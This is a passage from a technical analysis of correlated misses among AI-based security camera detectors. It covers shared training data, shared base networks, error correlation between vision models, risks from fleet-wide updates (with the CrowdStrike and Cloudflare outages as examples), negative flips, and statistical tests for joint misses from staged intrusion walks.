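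Voting helped on average in every condition they examined, but they object to relying on a gain that nobody has measured. The corresponding mistake for cameras would be to assume that a better detector makes a second camera more valuable, which was false in the earlier blind-spot example.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They tested 69 combinations drawn from five coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, 23 language models and three programming languages. Each combination received the original specification and made one attempt. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

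Of the 48 new programs, 27 never failed, compared with six of the 27 in 1986. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the earlier programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.) Two or more of the new programs still failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ten found in 1986, but it understates the dependence because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with its failures account for about 85 of the 115 expected. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with five expected.

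Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 1 contains them all, whereas the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the permitted radius were 2, a program with this error would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

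The error appeared in programs written in different languages and by different coding agents, although these differences were supposed to provide variety. Ron and colleagues could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different coding agents. A smaller group of failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. As with the cosines in 1986, two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers when precision was limited.

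Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible trios with majority voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they present as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But the results were almost all-or-nothing, with about 68% of the trios never failing and the worst failing 419 times. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs. Nearly a third of all trios contain at least two of those 18 programs, and each of these trios would then fail on all 419 inputs.

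When the program that failed 10,469 times was in a trio, its two partners could almost always outvote it. This accounts for much of the improvement, since that program produced more than half of all single-program failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each, so the benefit for a typical program was much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131 suggests. When two members of a trio shared the geometric error, they outvoted the correct program.

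The study covers a single, decades-old problem with one attempt per combination, and another run would probably change the exact counts. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the possible reasons for the overlap, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of shared data from that of the difficult geometry.

### From programs to cameras

All these experiments gave different programs the same input. Cameras that share a model run the same program on different inputs, and there is less evidence about that case. An experiment by Ammann and Knight, described in Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review of design diversity, comes closer. Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 1986 experiment on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the probability of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%. A second camera with the same model might similarly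 catch anywhere from almost none to nearly all of what the first one misses, depending on which weakness caused the misses.

The same review gives a more encouraging example from ordinary operation. Tandem's fault-tolerant computers ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step, and the pair survived 82% of the failures that the software caused. Many such failures happen only in a particular momentary state of the machine, which the second copy does not reach in quite the same way. Some camera misses may also depend on momentary conditions, such as an intruder's pose being briefly awkward from one angle. Other cameras would probably catch fewer than 82% of the misses caused by fog or unfamiliar clothing.

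The numbers from the program experiments don't transfer to cameras because the programs failed so rarely. In the 1986 data, an average pair of programs failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts. Applying that ratio to cameras could make shared weaknesses look disastrous, but for two cameras that each miss 10% of intrusions, the ratio can't exceed ten. Using the correlation instead could make shared weaknesses look negligible. It was only about 0.02 for an average pair of the 1986 programs, which would raise the two cameras' joint miss probability from 1% under independence to just under 1.2%.

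## Separate models trained on shared data

A site could buy detectors from two suppliers and run each on half of its cameras. The detectors would have different weights, so a flaw in one set would not affect every camera. But weights depend on training data, and the two suppliers may have used much the same data.

### What two suppliers may have in common

Few developers collect and label all their training images themselves. Many start with public collections such as ImageNet, which sorts photographs into categories, or COCO, which marks the positions of everyday objects, including people. They then add their own footage. If the public images lack some kind of scene and two suppliers' own footage lacks it too, neither supplier's detector is trained on it.

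Labels can also omit objects, because the people who draw the boxes overlook some and follow rules for skipping others, such as figures below a certain size. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels for 600 COCO images omitted 13.1% of the 4,666 objects in them, and that a corrected set still omitted 6.1%. Training normally treats an unlabelled person as background and adjusts the weights towards ignoring similar people. If the omitted people are mostly small or half hidden, detectors of any design will tend to become worse at detecting such people.

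Suppliers may also start from the same base network, which someone else has trained on general pictures. They then fine-tune it by keeping most of its layers and retraining the rest on their own images. Sandia's experimental alarm filter began this way. Two products with different names could therefore share many weights.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can all lose it to one disease. Computer security specialists have long compared this risk to that of machines running the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the idea in a mathematical model of decisions such as hiring and lending.

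Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm, whose ranking is more accurate but identical for both firms. They prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, using the algorithm can be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the list the first firm used, whereas its own ranking would give it a separate assessment of the remaining applicants. This can happen without any sudden change that makes the algorithm less accurate.

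The theorem does not apply directly to cameras, because they don't compete for intruders, but the choice between accuracy and variety is similar. Suppose a shared detector misses 5% of intrusions at each of two cameras, with a miss correlation of 0.5. About 2.6% of intrusions would get past both cameras. With two less accurate detectors that each miss 10%, and a correlation of 0.1, only 1.9% would get past both.

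In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure, called outcome homogenization, of the extent to which separate systems reject the same people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) cite that work in *Monoculture Robust Learning* to support the idea that shared components, such as a common base network, make these shared rejections more frequent. They ask whether a developer with only one training set can still produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input.

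### Errors from the data and errors from the random start

Cohen and colleagues measure what they call the conjunctive error, which is 1 if all k models are wrong about an input and 0 otherwise. If every input is an intrusion, the average conjunctive error is the probability that all k models miss an intrusion when they process the same picture.

Here q_x is the chance that a newly trained model is wrong about x, taken over all the training sets the developer might have collected and all the ways training might have gone. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function for programs has the same form, with programmers in place of training runs. If k developers each collected their own random data, all k models would be wrong about x with probability q_xᵏ. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, even separate development would not make misses independent across all intrusions, because some intrusions are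 harder than others for any model of that type.

Sharing the data adds a further source of correlation. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. For one input, imagine a grid with a row for every possible seed and a column for every possible training set. Each cell records whether the resulting model is right or wrong. Suppose 20% of the cells are wrong, and a developer trains three models on one training set with three different seeds:

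| Where the wrong cells are | One model is wrong | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They fill 20% of the columns (unlucky training sets) | 20% | 20% |
| They fill 20% of the rows (unlucky seeds) | 20% | 0.8% |

Retraining a model on the same data with a new seed reproduces errors caused by the data but may correct errors caused by the original seed. In real models, both the data and the seed presumably contribute to errors.

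Cohen and colleagues prove that the second pattern roughly holds for replicable training methods, meaning those in which a given seed nearly always leads to the same prediction whichever training set the developer happened to collect. Since the training set hardly matters for these methods, the seed must account for most of the errors, so the errors vary from seed to seed.

The guarantee is weak unless the consistency is very high. Suppose that, for a given seed, two training sets lead to different predictions about x at most 1% of the time, and q_x is 0.1. Under the theorem, the probability that three models all fail is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)³, or 2.7%, for at least 90% of training sets. There is no limit for the other 10%, so the overall guarantee is no better than the 10% error of a single model. Greater consistency requires far more data. Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical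 to collect enough data to give each model its own share, unless the developer needs replicability for some other reason.

### Conditions missing from the images

If a condition occurs in a fraction f of images, a random set of N images contains no example of it with probability

(1 − f)ᴺ

For a condition found in 1 of 10,000 images, this gives:

| Images in the set | Examples expected | Chance of no example |
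|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.135 |
| 60,000 | 6 | 0.0025 |

Every additional 23,000 images divide the chance by ten. Cohen and colleagues show that in the worst case, no training method can avoid this logarithmic growth in the number of images needed.

In the proof's example, several models cannot make up for the gap by responding to anything unfamiliar. Only one unknown input out of many should get a "yes", and a model with a low overall error rate can output "yes" for only a few of the inputs absent from its training set. Several such models together still cover a small part of those inputs, and at least half the time they all miss the one that should get a "yes". A video detector is similarly constrained, because alarming on every odd shape would flood the operators with nuisance alarms. But it should do better than this worst case, since a person in an unfamiliar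 condition usually still resembles the people in the training images.

If three suppliers use the same 20,000 images, the probability that all three lack examples of the condition is 0.135. If each collects its own 20,000 at random, that probability falls to 0.135³, or 0.0025, the same as for one pooled set of 60,000. Pooling gives every model about six examples to learn from instead of two, which may matter because one or two are hardly enough. Separate sets also do less well under majority voting, since the probability that at least two of the three suppliers lack examples is about 0.05.

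These figures assume that every image is a separate random draw, which makes most video collections look more complete than they are. If the 20,000 images are frames from 200 clips, and the condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 clips, the chance that the set lacks it is 98%, not 13.5%. A supplier that films only in a mild climate will never record heavy snow, however many images it collects.

### Training on separate halves

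A developer with a fixed number of images could train two models on all of them or give each model half. Cohen and colleagues argue for halves in some cases, using a result by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The result assumes that training chooses from a set of rules that includes one that is right about every input, and that it finds a rule that fits all its images. Suppose each half has n images and the set of rules has VC dimension d, a measure of its flexibility. In the worst case, a model trained on all the images has an average error of order (d/n) × log(n/d). For two models trained on separate halves, the average probability that both are wrong on the same input is at most of order d/n. Splitting therefore removes the logarithm, which is about 7 when n is 1,000 times d. The theory doesn't specify the constants, however, and they could change the comparison for a real detector.

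Two models trained on separate images can fail together less often than one shared model, even if each is worse on its own. Suppose a model always handles the rare condition if its training set included an example, and otherwise has an even chance of handling it. A model trained on all 20,000 images has a 0.135 probability of having seen no example, so it gets the condition wrong with probability 0.135 × 0.5, or 6.8%, and two cameras running it are both wrong just as often. For a model trained on 10,000 images, the probability of having seen no example is 0.368, so it gets the condition wrong with probability 0.368 × 0.5, or 18.4%, but two such models trained on separate images are both wrong only 3.4% of the time.

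However, two models trained on all 20,000 images from different random starts would also both be wrong 3.4% of the time (0.135 × 0.5 × 0.5), if each had an even chance of being wrong in the same 13.5% of cases and their errors there were independent. Each would also be more accurate on its own than a model trained on only part of the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues compare splitting the data with using one model twice, so their result does not show that splitting is better than training two models on all the data.

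Small experiments give little support for splitting either. Gottschalk and colleagues, whose tests with different views of digits came up earlier, also trained pairs of networks on the same or separate images and measured the correlation between their errors. One task was to recognise handwritten letters, the other to sort tiny colour photographs into ten categories. Their correlations and accuracies imply how often both networks were wrong:

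| Task and training images | Average error | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same images | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate images | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs, same images | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Photographs, separate images | 33.9% | 0.66 | 26% |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors but also made them less accurate. Both networks were wrong at the same time about as often as before on letters, and more often on photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues say that they trained every network on half of the available images to make the comparison fair, which leaves the loss of accuracy unexplained. If accuracy on letters had stayed the same, both networks would have been wrong at the same time on about 5.4% of images, a modest improvement. The only change of architecture they tried, adding a layer to one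 network, barely changed the correlation.

### A shared base network

Cohen and colleagues treat the quality of a base network as another random variable. A model fine-tuned from base network B is wrong about a given input with probability q_B. If fine-tuning is otherwise independent, the earlier calculation for fog applies, with the base network in place of the weather. The probability that k models are all wrong is E[q_Bᵏ] if they share a base and (E[q_B])ᵏ if each has its own.

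Suppose that, on some kind of scene, models built on one in ten base networks are wrong 90% of the time, and models built on the rest are wrong 1% of the time. An average model is then wrong 9.9% of the time. Three models with separate bases would all be wrong at once about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 7.3% for three models that share a base.

Unlike fog, which clears, a bad base network remains a problem until somebody replaces it. If a site's suppliers all used that network, its three models would all miss the same 73% of such intrusions, night after night. Cohen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the models again from the same base would not generally fix this, because the fault is in the base itself.

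The theory identifies which kinds of sharing can matter, but it cannot predict how strongly two commercial detectors' misses are correlated. It deals with yes-or-no classification, its strongest results describe worst cases, and its examples are banks and employers that reject the same person. Measurements of real vision models give a better idea of how large the correlation is.

### How often vision models make the same mistakes

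Two accurate models agree on most images simply because both are usually right. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements:

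κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If two models that are each 95% accurate agreed on 95% of images, κ would be (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47. When two models have the same error rate, κ equals the correlation between their errors, which corresponds to the miss correlation ρ.

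Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen standard networks, all trained on ImageNet, on ordinary photographs, silhouettes, line drawings and pictures of one object with the surface texture of another. Networks from the same family agreed most on average, but the highest agreement score, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Different architectures did not reliably lead to different mistakes when the networks were trained on the same images.

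People and the networks made quite different mistakes. On the pictures with swapped textures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. A person watching the same video might therefore be a more independent check than a second network, although operators at most sites look only after an alarm.

Newer models may differ more in how closely their errors match people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* compares models with a panel of ten people. The correlation between whether a model was right about an image and the share of people who were right was 0.53 for SigLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose AI model. Averaging over ten people removes individual slips, so these figures are not comparable with κ between two individuals. But they suggest that some models tend to fail on the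 same images as people, which would make a human check on those models less independent.

To separate the effects of architecture and data, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared ResNet-50 with many other models on ImageNet's test photographs. They limited the main comparison to models that were right 74–78% of the time, so that differences in accuracy would not obscure the result. Their statistic, error inconsistency, is the share of images that exactly one of two models gets right. Together with the individual accuracies, it determines how often both are wrong and how strongly their errors correlate:

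| Second model, compared with ResNet-50 | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and images, new random start | 8.5% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Different architecture, same images | 10–15% | 17–19% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Different or larger image collection | 12–23% | 13–17% | 0.37–0.65 |

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on roughly 5–6% of images. Even the best pair more than doubled that.

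Retraining from a new random start left the errors highly correlated, so few of them were due to an unlucky seed. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation a little. Changing the images lowered it more, but the bottom row of the table covers several kinds of change. The 0.65 in that row comes from a model first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and it is no lower than the correlation for some models that differed only in architecture. The lowest correlations, 0.37 and 0.41, come from ALIGN and CLIP, which were trained on separately collected images and to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories. SimCLR, which used the original images but a different training method, had a correlation of about 0.65. Getting well below that seems to require changing both the images and the method, though a handful of models is thin evidence.

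Training on separately collected images also changed what the models were good at. One version of CLIP did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Networks that differed only in architecture did not specialize in this way. Perimeter cameras might show a similar difference between a detector trained mostly on city streets and one trained on open country at night.

Mistakes in the test labels can exaggerate all these correlations. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "dog", two networks that both answer "wolf" are both counted as wrong. This may partly explain another finding by Gottschalk and colleagues, who sorted their test images by how confident the two networks were. On the images with the highest confidence, the correlation between errors was close to 1 even for networks trained on separate images. For those networks, it was only about 0.25 on the images with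 the lowest confidence. Some of the confident shared errors may be correct answers to mislabelled images, while others may be real blind spots, and somebody would have to look at the images to tell which.

Most of these figures come from models that choose one category for a whole picture, whereas a security detector has to find a person somewhere in a scene. Nagao and Machida's simulated drive, which used object detectors of different designs, gave a correlation of roughly 0.4, at the lower end of the range. If two detectors each miss 10% of intrusions, both would miss 4.6% at a correlation of 0.4 and 6.9% at 0.65, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. On these numbers, a second supplier is worth having, but an analyst who treated the two detectors as independent would understate the probability of a joint miss about five- to sevenfold. Two cameras with different views should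 do somewhat better, since these tests gave both models the same picture.

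## Software updates that reach every camera at once

Cameras that share a model usually share its updates. A supplier who retrains the detector or changes its alarm threshold can send the new version to every camera at a site in one night. Before the update, the cameras may have missed different intrusions because their views differed or because some ran an older version. If the new version has a serious fault, every camera that receives it will have the same fault.

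Take three cameras that miss independently, each with probability 0.1, except that a faulty version blinds all of them for 3 days a year. On those days the joint miss probability is 1, and on the other 362 it is 0.001. The average for the year is

(3/365) × 1 + (362/365) × 0.001 ≈ 0.009

The calculation is the same as for fog, with bad versions in place of foggy nights. The fault makes a joint miss nine times as likely but raises each camera's own miss probability only from 0.1 to 0.107. Anyone who checks the cameras' yearly scores one at a time will see almost no change. The miss correlation over the year also looks harmless, at about 0.07.

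A fourth camera hardly helps if it receives the same update, but it helps a great deal if two of the four keep the old version:

| Cameras | Joint miss, normal days | Joint miss, 3 faulty days | Average for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all updated | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0092 |
| Four, all updated | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0083 |
| Four, two updated | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The yearly average is accurate only if the timing of intrusions is unrelated to the fault. For a site that must be secure every day, the column for the faulty days may matter more.

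### One update from start to finish

If a detector misses people in falling snow, the supplier may collect snowy footage, label it and retrain the model. But if the supplier uses the old version to help label the footage, some of the people it missed will enter the new training set as background. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes the general problem that the change in conditions that prompts a developer to retrain may also corrupt the new model.

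Next, someone has to set the alarm threshold. The new weights may distinguish people from deer better but still give people slightly lower scores. A person who used to score 0.55 might now score 0.48 and no longer set off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The supplier might also raise the threshold to reduce nuisance alarms from deer, and the cameras would then miss some intruders too.

The supplier then tests the new version, probably on footage from other places, and releases it. During installation, a camera can receive the wrong file or keep a setting meant for the old version. A subtler fault occurs when the camera prepares its pictures differently from how the supplier prepared the training pictures. If the camera shrinks them more, for example, distant people may become too small to detect, even though the software runs without an error. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*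 (2026) recommends using the same preparation code in training and on the camera to prevent this.

Once the new version is running, the site's old test results, even thirty alarms in thirty tests, are evidence only about the version that was tested. Some faults also appear only in certain conditions, so if an update installed in June has a fault that occurs in snow, it may not show up until December.

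### CrowdStrike's 21st field

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how suddenly one update can disable many machines. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack, and the company sends out new detection rules in small files. The outage did not involve cameras or a fault in a learned model.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule introduced that February. The rule's definition listed 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Tests did not expose the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it. The first several rule files sent to customers also accepted any value there. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The company's checking program approved the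 rule because the program was also built for 21 inputs. Computers that received the rule tried to read a value beyond the end of the list and crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices had worked normally the day before, even though they already had the mismatch. For about five months, each successful update had looked like evidence that the next one would be safe.

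### Failures that operators can and cannot see

A bad file sent out by accident at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other businesses, caused both an obvious failure and a less obvious one. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a machine-learning model scores every request to estimate whether it comes from a person or an automated program. The company refreshes a file of inputs for this model every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it past a size limit.

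Machines running the newer traffic software returned error pages. Those running the older software showed no errors but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots then blocked genuine visitors too, which somebody would soon notice. A person detector that scored every picture zero would instead raise no alarms, and to its operators this would look the same as a night when nobody came.

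When cameras fail visibly, the site can post guards until they work again, and an analyst can calculate P(I) separately for those hours. After a silent failure, the analyst keeps using the old detection probability. Silent failures last longer, so they can do more damage even when they are much less severe. A fault that hides one intrusion in ten from every camera for 60 days lets through as many intruders, on average, as six days of total blindness. For the three cameras, it would raise the yearly joint miss probability to about 0.017, almost twice the figure for the three blind days. If nobody found the fault all year, the probability would be 0.101.

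Routine checks might not reveal a fault in an update. If the fault made the cameras miss only people who crawl, an employee who tested them by walking past each one every morning would still set off the alarm.

### Negative flips

An update can lose some cases even when it works as intended and improves the average. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these losses negative flips: cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all test cases. Yan and colleagues measured it for networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, later studied updates that also doubled the number of categories, and counted flips only in the original ones:

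| Update | Old error | New error | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Larger network of another design | 30.2% | 22.9% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Larger network, twice the categories (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.6% | 22.3% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

In the second row, the error rate fell by more than four percentage points, but the new network failed on 7% of the pictures that the old one had classified correctly. In the first row, training the same network again on the same images brought no improvement and moved 6.4% of the pictures from right to wrong. Flips also occurred when Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights on a collection of nature photographs. The second network got 7.8% of the pictures wrong that the first had got right.

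Adding categories may be the most relevant change for perimeter cameras, because a supplier might train a detector to recognise deer or drones. When Ricci and colleagues doubled the number of categories without enlarging the network, its error rate on the original categories rose from 25.6% to 28.4%. For 9.2% of the pictures in those categories, its answer changed from right to wrong.

Developers can reduce flips but have not eliminated them. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, most heavily where the old one was right. This cut the flips in the first row from 6.4% to 2.4% but slightly raised the error rate. Ricci and colleagues cut the flips in the last row to 3.5% and also lowered the error rate, but they had to train an additional network.

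The old model's low confidence seems to be only a partial guide to which cases an update will lose. Yan and colleagues found that pictures that flipped from right to wrong tended to be uncertain ones, but many other pictures were uncertain too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to language models. The old model's low confidence explained only some of the flips, and a smaller share on harder tasks, and no other signal worked for every update. Those models answer questions and write code, so the details may not carry over to video. Still, a site probably shouldn't assume that the intrusions at risk are the ones its old detector barely caught.

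For a group of cameras, it also matters whether they miss the same intrusions after an update. Suppose three cameras watch the same area, and with the old version each missed 10% of intrusions, independently of the others. With the new version each misses only 8%, but 3% of all intrusions are of a kind that the new version misses from every view. Each camera now misses fewer intrusions, but the chance that all three miss the same one has risen from 0.001 to 0.030.

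### Releasing an update in stages

After the CrowdStrike outage, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and CISA's Australian counterpart (ACSC) published advice for software suppliers in *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). They recommend that a supplier release a new version to its own staff first, then to a small group of customers (a canary release), then gradually to everyone else. They also recommend that the supplier be able to halt the release at any point and restore the previous version (a rollback). CrowdStrike adopted a similar scheme for its rule files, with a waiting period after each stage, and gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files.

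The waiting period in a staged release is useful only if somebody can tell that the new version is worse. Crashes and frequent nuisance alarms should show up within hours, but missed intruders won't, because a miss leaves no record. A staged release on its own therefore mainly protects against visible faults.

Finding silent misses requires comparing the new version with the old one on the same video. In a shadow deployment, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* describes, the new version processes live data and logs its outputs, but nobody acts on them. The old version would go on raising the alarms, and someone would review each case in which it alarmed and the new one did not. Many of these would be deer that the new version was right to ignore. Any that showed a person would be negative flips, meaning the old version detected the person and the new one did not. Employees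 and patrols would supply some examples of people, but few of people crawling.

A site can also keep recordings of staged intrusions and run every new version on them. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) proposes such a fixed collection of critical cases for language software. If the old version detected 300 recorded intrusions and the new one also detects all 300, the negative flip rate among such intrusions is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the conditions in the recordings. Live comparison is limited in the same way, since running it for two dry weeks doesn't test detection in snow. A change in the weather partway through a live comparison can also be mistaken for a change in the detector.

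Cloudflare's rollback was fairly simple. Engineers restored an earlier file, and most traffic recovered about three hours after the trouble began. But a detector depends on its settings and on the software that prepares its images, so a site has to restore these together with the model weights. Otherwise it could end up running the old weights with the new version's threshold, a combination nobody had tested.

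Automatic rollback also needs a trigger. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a robot system that restored the previous version of a skill whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. The experiment introduced three faulty versions in each of four runs. The system caught all three in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the drops stayed within 15%. This would be harder with security cameras, because a camera system has no running measure of missed intruders to compare with a limit.

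### The cost of waiting

A site that delays an update keeps the faults the update would have fixed. In *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, says that CrowdStrike's software still works with updates paused but becomes less effective over time. CISA, FBI and ACSC suggest considering a different pace for urgent security fixes than for routine changes, and they warn that attackers can study a published fix to learn about the fault in systems that still have it.

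In the earlier blind-spot example, three cameras all missed the same 5% of intrusions. If a new version removes the blind spot, waiting 30 days to install it loses as much protection as 1.5 days of total blindness. If the new version might also have a fault that would blind every camera for three days, waiting to avoid it is worthwhile only if the fault is more likely than not. If the fault would instead silently hide one intrusion in ten for 60 days, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of the fault is above a quarter and the site would find it during the wait.

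A site with overlapping cameras can avoid most of this dilemma by updating one camera in each group first:

| Cameras updated | Joint miss if the new version works | Joint miss if it detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| One of three | 0.003 | 0.053 |
| All three | 0.0001 | 1 |

Updating one camera provides most of the benefit, and if the new version is useless, the group still performs almost as well as before. These figures assume that an alarm from any one camera is enough and that, outside the blind spot, the two versions miss independently. The second assumption is optimistic because successive versions have a lot in common. In Yan and colleagues' update to a larger network, the correlation between the old and new networks' errors works out to about 0.65.

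The order of installation also matters. Updating the whole north side first and the south side a month later may be easier for a technician, but it would leave every camera on the north side dependent on the new version. A central server or a shared alarm filter can be partly updated only if it runs both versions at once.

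## Testing whether cameras at a site miss together

The earlier calculations used miss correlations that were either invented or borrowed from other kinds of software. A site can estimate its own by staging intrusions, but only if it records which cameras missed each intrusion.

Suppose testers walk through camera 1's view 200 times on Monday and through camera 2's view 200 times on Tuesday, and each camera misses 20 walks. Each camera's miss probability is about 0.1, but because the cameras faced different walks, the testers can't count how many both would have missed. With more walks of this kind, they could estimate each camera's miss probability more precisely, but the joint miss probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.1.

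Even a large test can fail to show whether sensors miss together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Gathering Performance Data*, a set of training slides, includes a plan for testing two motion sensors of the same make and model. The plan calls for 63 sets of 36 approaches, or 2,268 results. But it counts the tests of each unit separately, 45 sets for one and 18 for the other, so it doesn't provide for recording whether both units missed the same approach.

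### One row for each walk

To find joint misses, a site needs a table with one row for each staged intrusion and one column for each camera up to the critical detection point:

| Walk | Conditions | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Night, rain, tester A | Alarm | Miss | Alarm |
| 2 | Night, rain, tester B | Miss | Miss | Alarm |
| 3 | Day, clear, tester A | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

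Testers should finish the walk even after an alarm. If they stop at the first alarm, the table won't show whether the later cameras would have detected them, so the analyst can't use it for a path that starts elsewhere. The table will still show how often a tester passed every camera undetected, which is enough to calculate P(I) for the path they walked.

Because a detection requires correct assessment, the row should also show whether an alarm filter passed the alarm on and what the operator decided. (Operators who know about the test will probably do better than usual.)

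Recording each camera's highest confidence score also helps. Sandia National Laboratories points out that yes-or-no results require more testing than measured signals. Four alarms in five trials suggest a detection rate of 80%, but they support a rate of only at least 34% at 95% confidence. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, two cameras that score a person at 0.51 and 0.52 have nearly missed together, yet their alarms look the same as if both had scored 0.95. Scores that fall together in rain are therefore an early sign of correlation. Using the scores to estimate how often both cameras would miss requires a further assumption about how the scores are distributed.

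### The Knight–Leveson test with cameras

The test that Knight and Leveson used to reject independence among their 27 programs also works for cameras. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the shares of walks that the three cameras miss. If the misses are independent, the probabilities that no camera misses a walk, that exactly one does and that more than one does are

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + p₃/(1 − p₃)]

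P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If two or more cameras miss K of the n walks, the test statistic is

z = (K − n P_more) / √(n P_more (1 − P_more))

For three cameras that each miss 10% of walks, P_more is 0.028, so independence predicts 5.6 such walks in 200. Suppose the site counts 12:

| Result of the walk | Walks out of 200 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| No camera misses | 154 | 145.8 |
| One misses | 34 | 48.6 |
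| Two miss | 10 | 5.4 |
| All three miss | 2 | 0.2 |

Then z is about 2.7, above the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson required for 99% confidence.

The formula's normal approximation was fine for a million inputs but is rough for 200 walks, where the expected count is only 5.6. The exact binomial probability of 12 or more walks with at least two misses is 1.1%, so the evidence is weaker than the formula suggests and falls just short of 99% confidence, which would require 13 such walks. A computer can avoid the approximation by shuffling each camera's column separately, thousands of times. Shuffling preserves the number of misses by each camera but breaks any link between cameras. The analyst then checks how often a shuffled table has at least 12 walks with two or more misses.

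A low z is weak evidence of independence. If the true correlation were 0.2, with difficulty following the beta distribution used earlier, two or more cameras would miss the same walk about 12.3 times in 200 on average. A test with a threshold of 13 such walks would fail to detect the correlation about half the time.

### Estimating how strong the correlation is

For two cameras, the estimated miss correlation is

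ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁₂ is the share of walks that both miss. Suppose that, in the 200 walks above, cameras 1 and 2 both missed 6 and each of the other two pairs missed 5, counting the two walks that all three missed. The three correlations are 0.22, 0.17 and 0.17, with an average of 0.19. The estimated joint miss probability for all three cameras is 2/200, or 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that independence would give.

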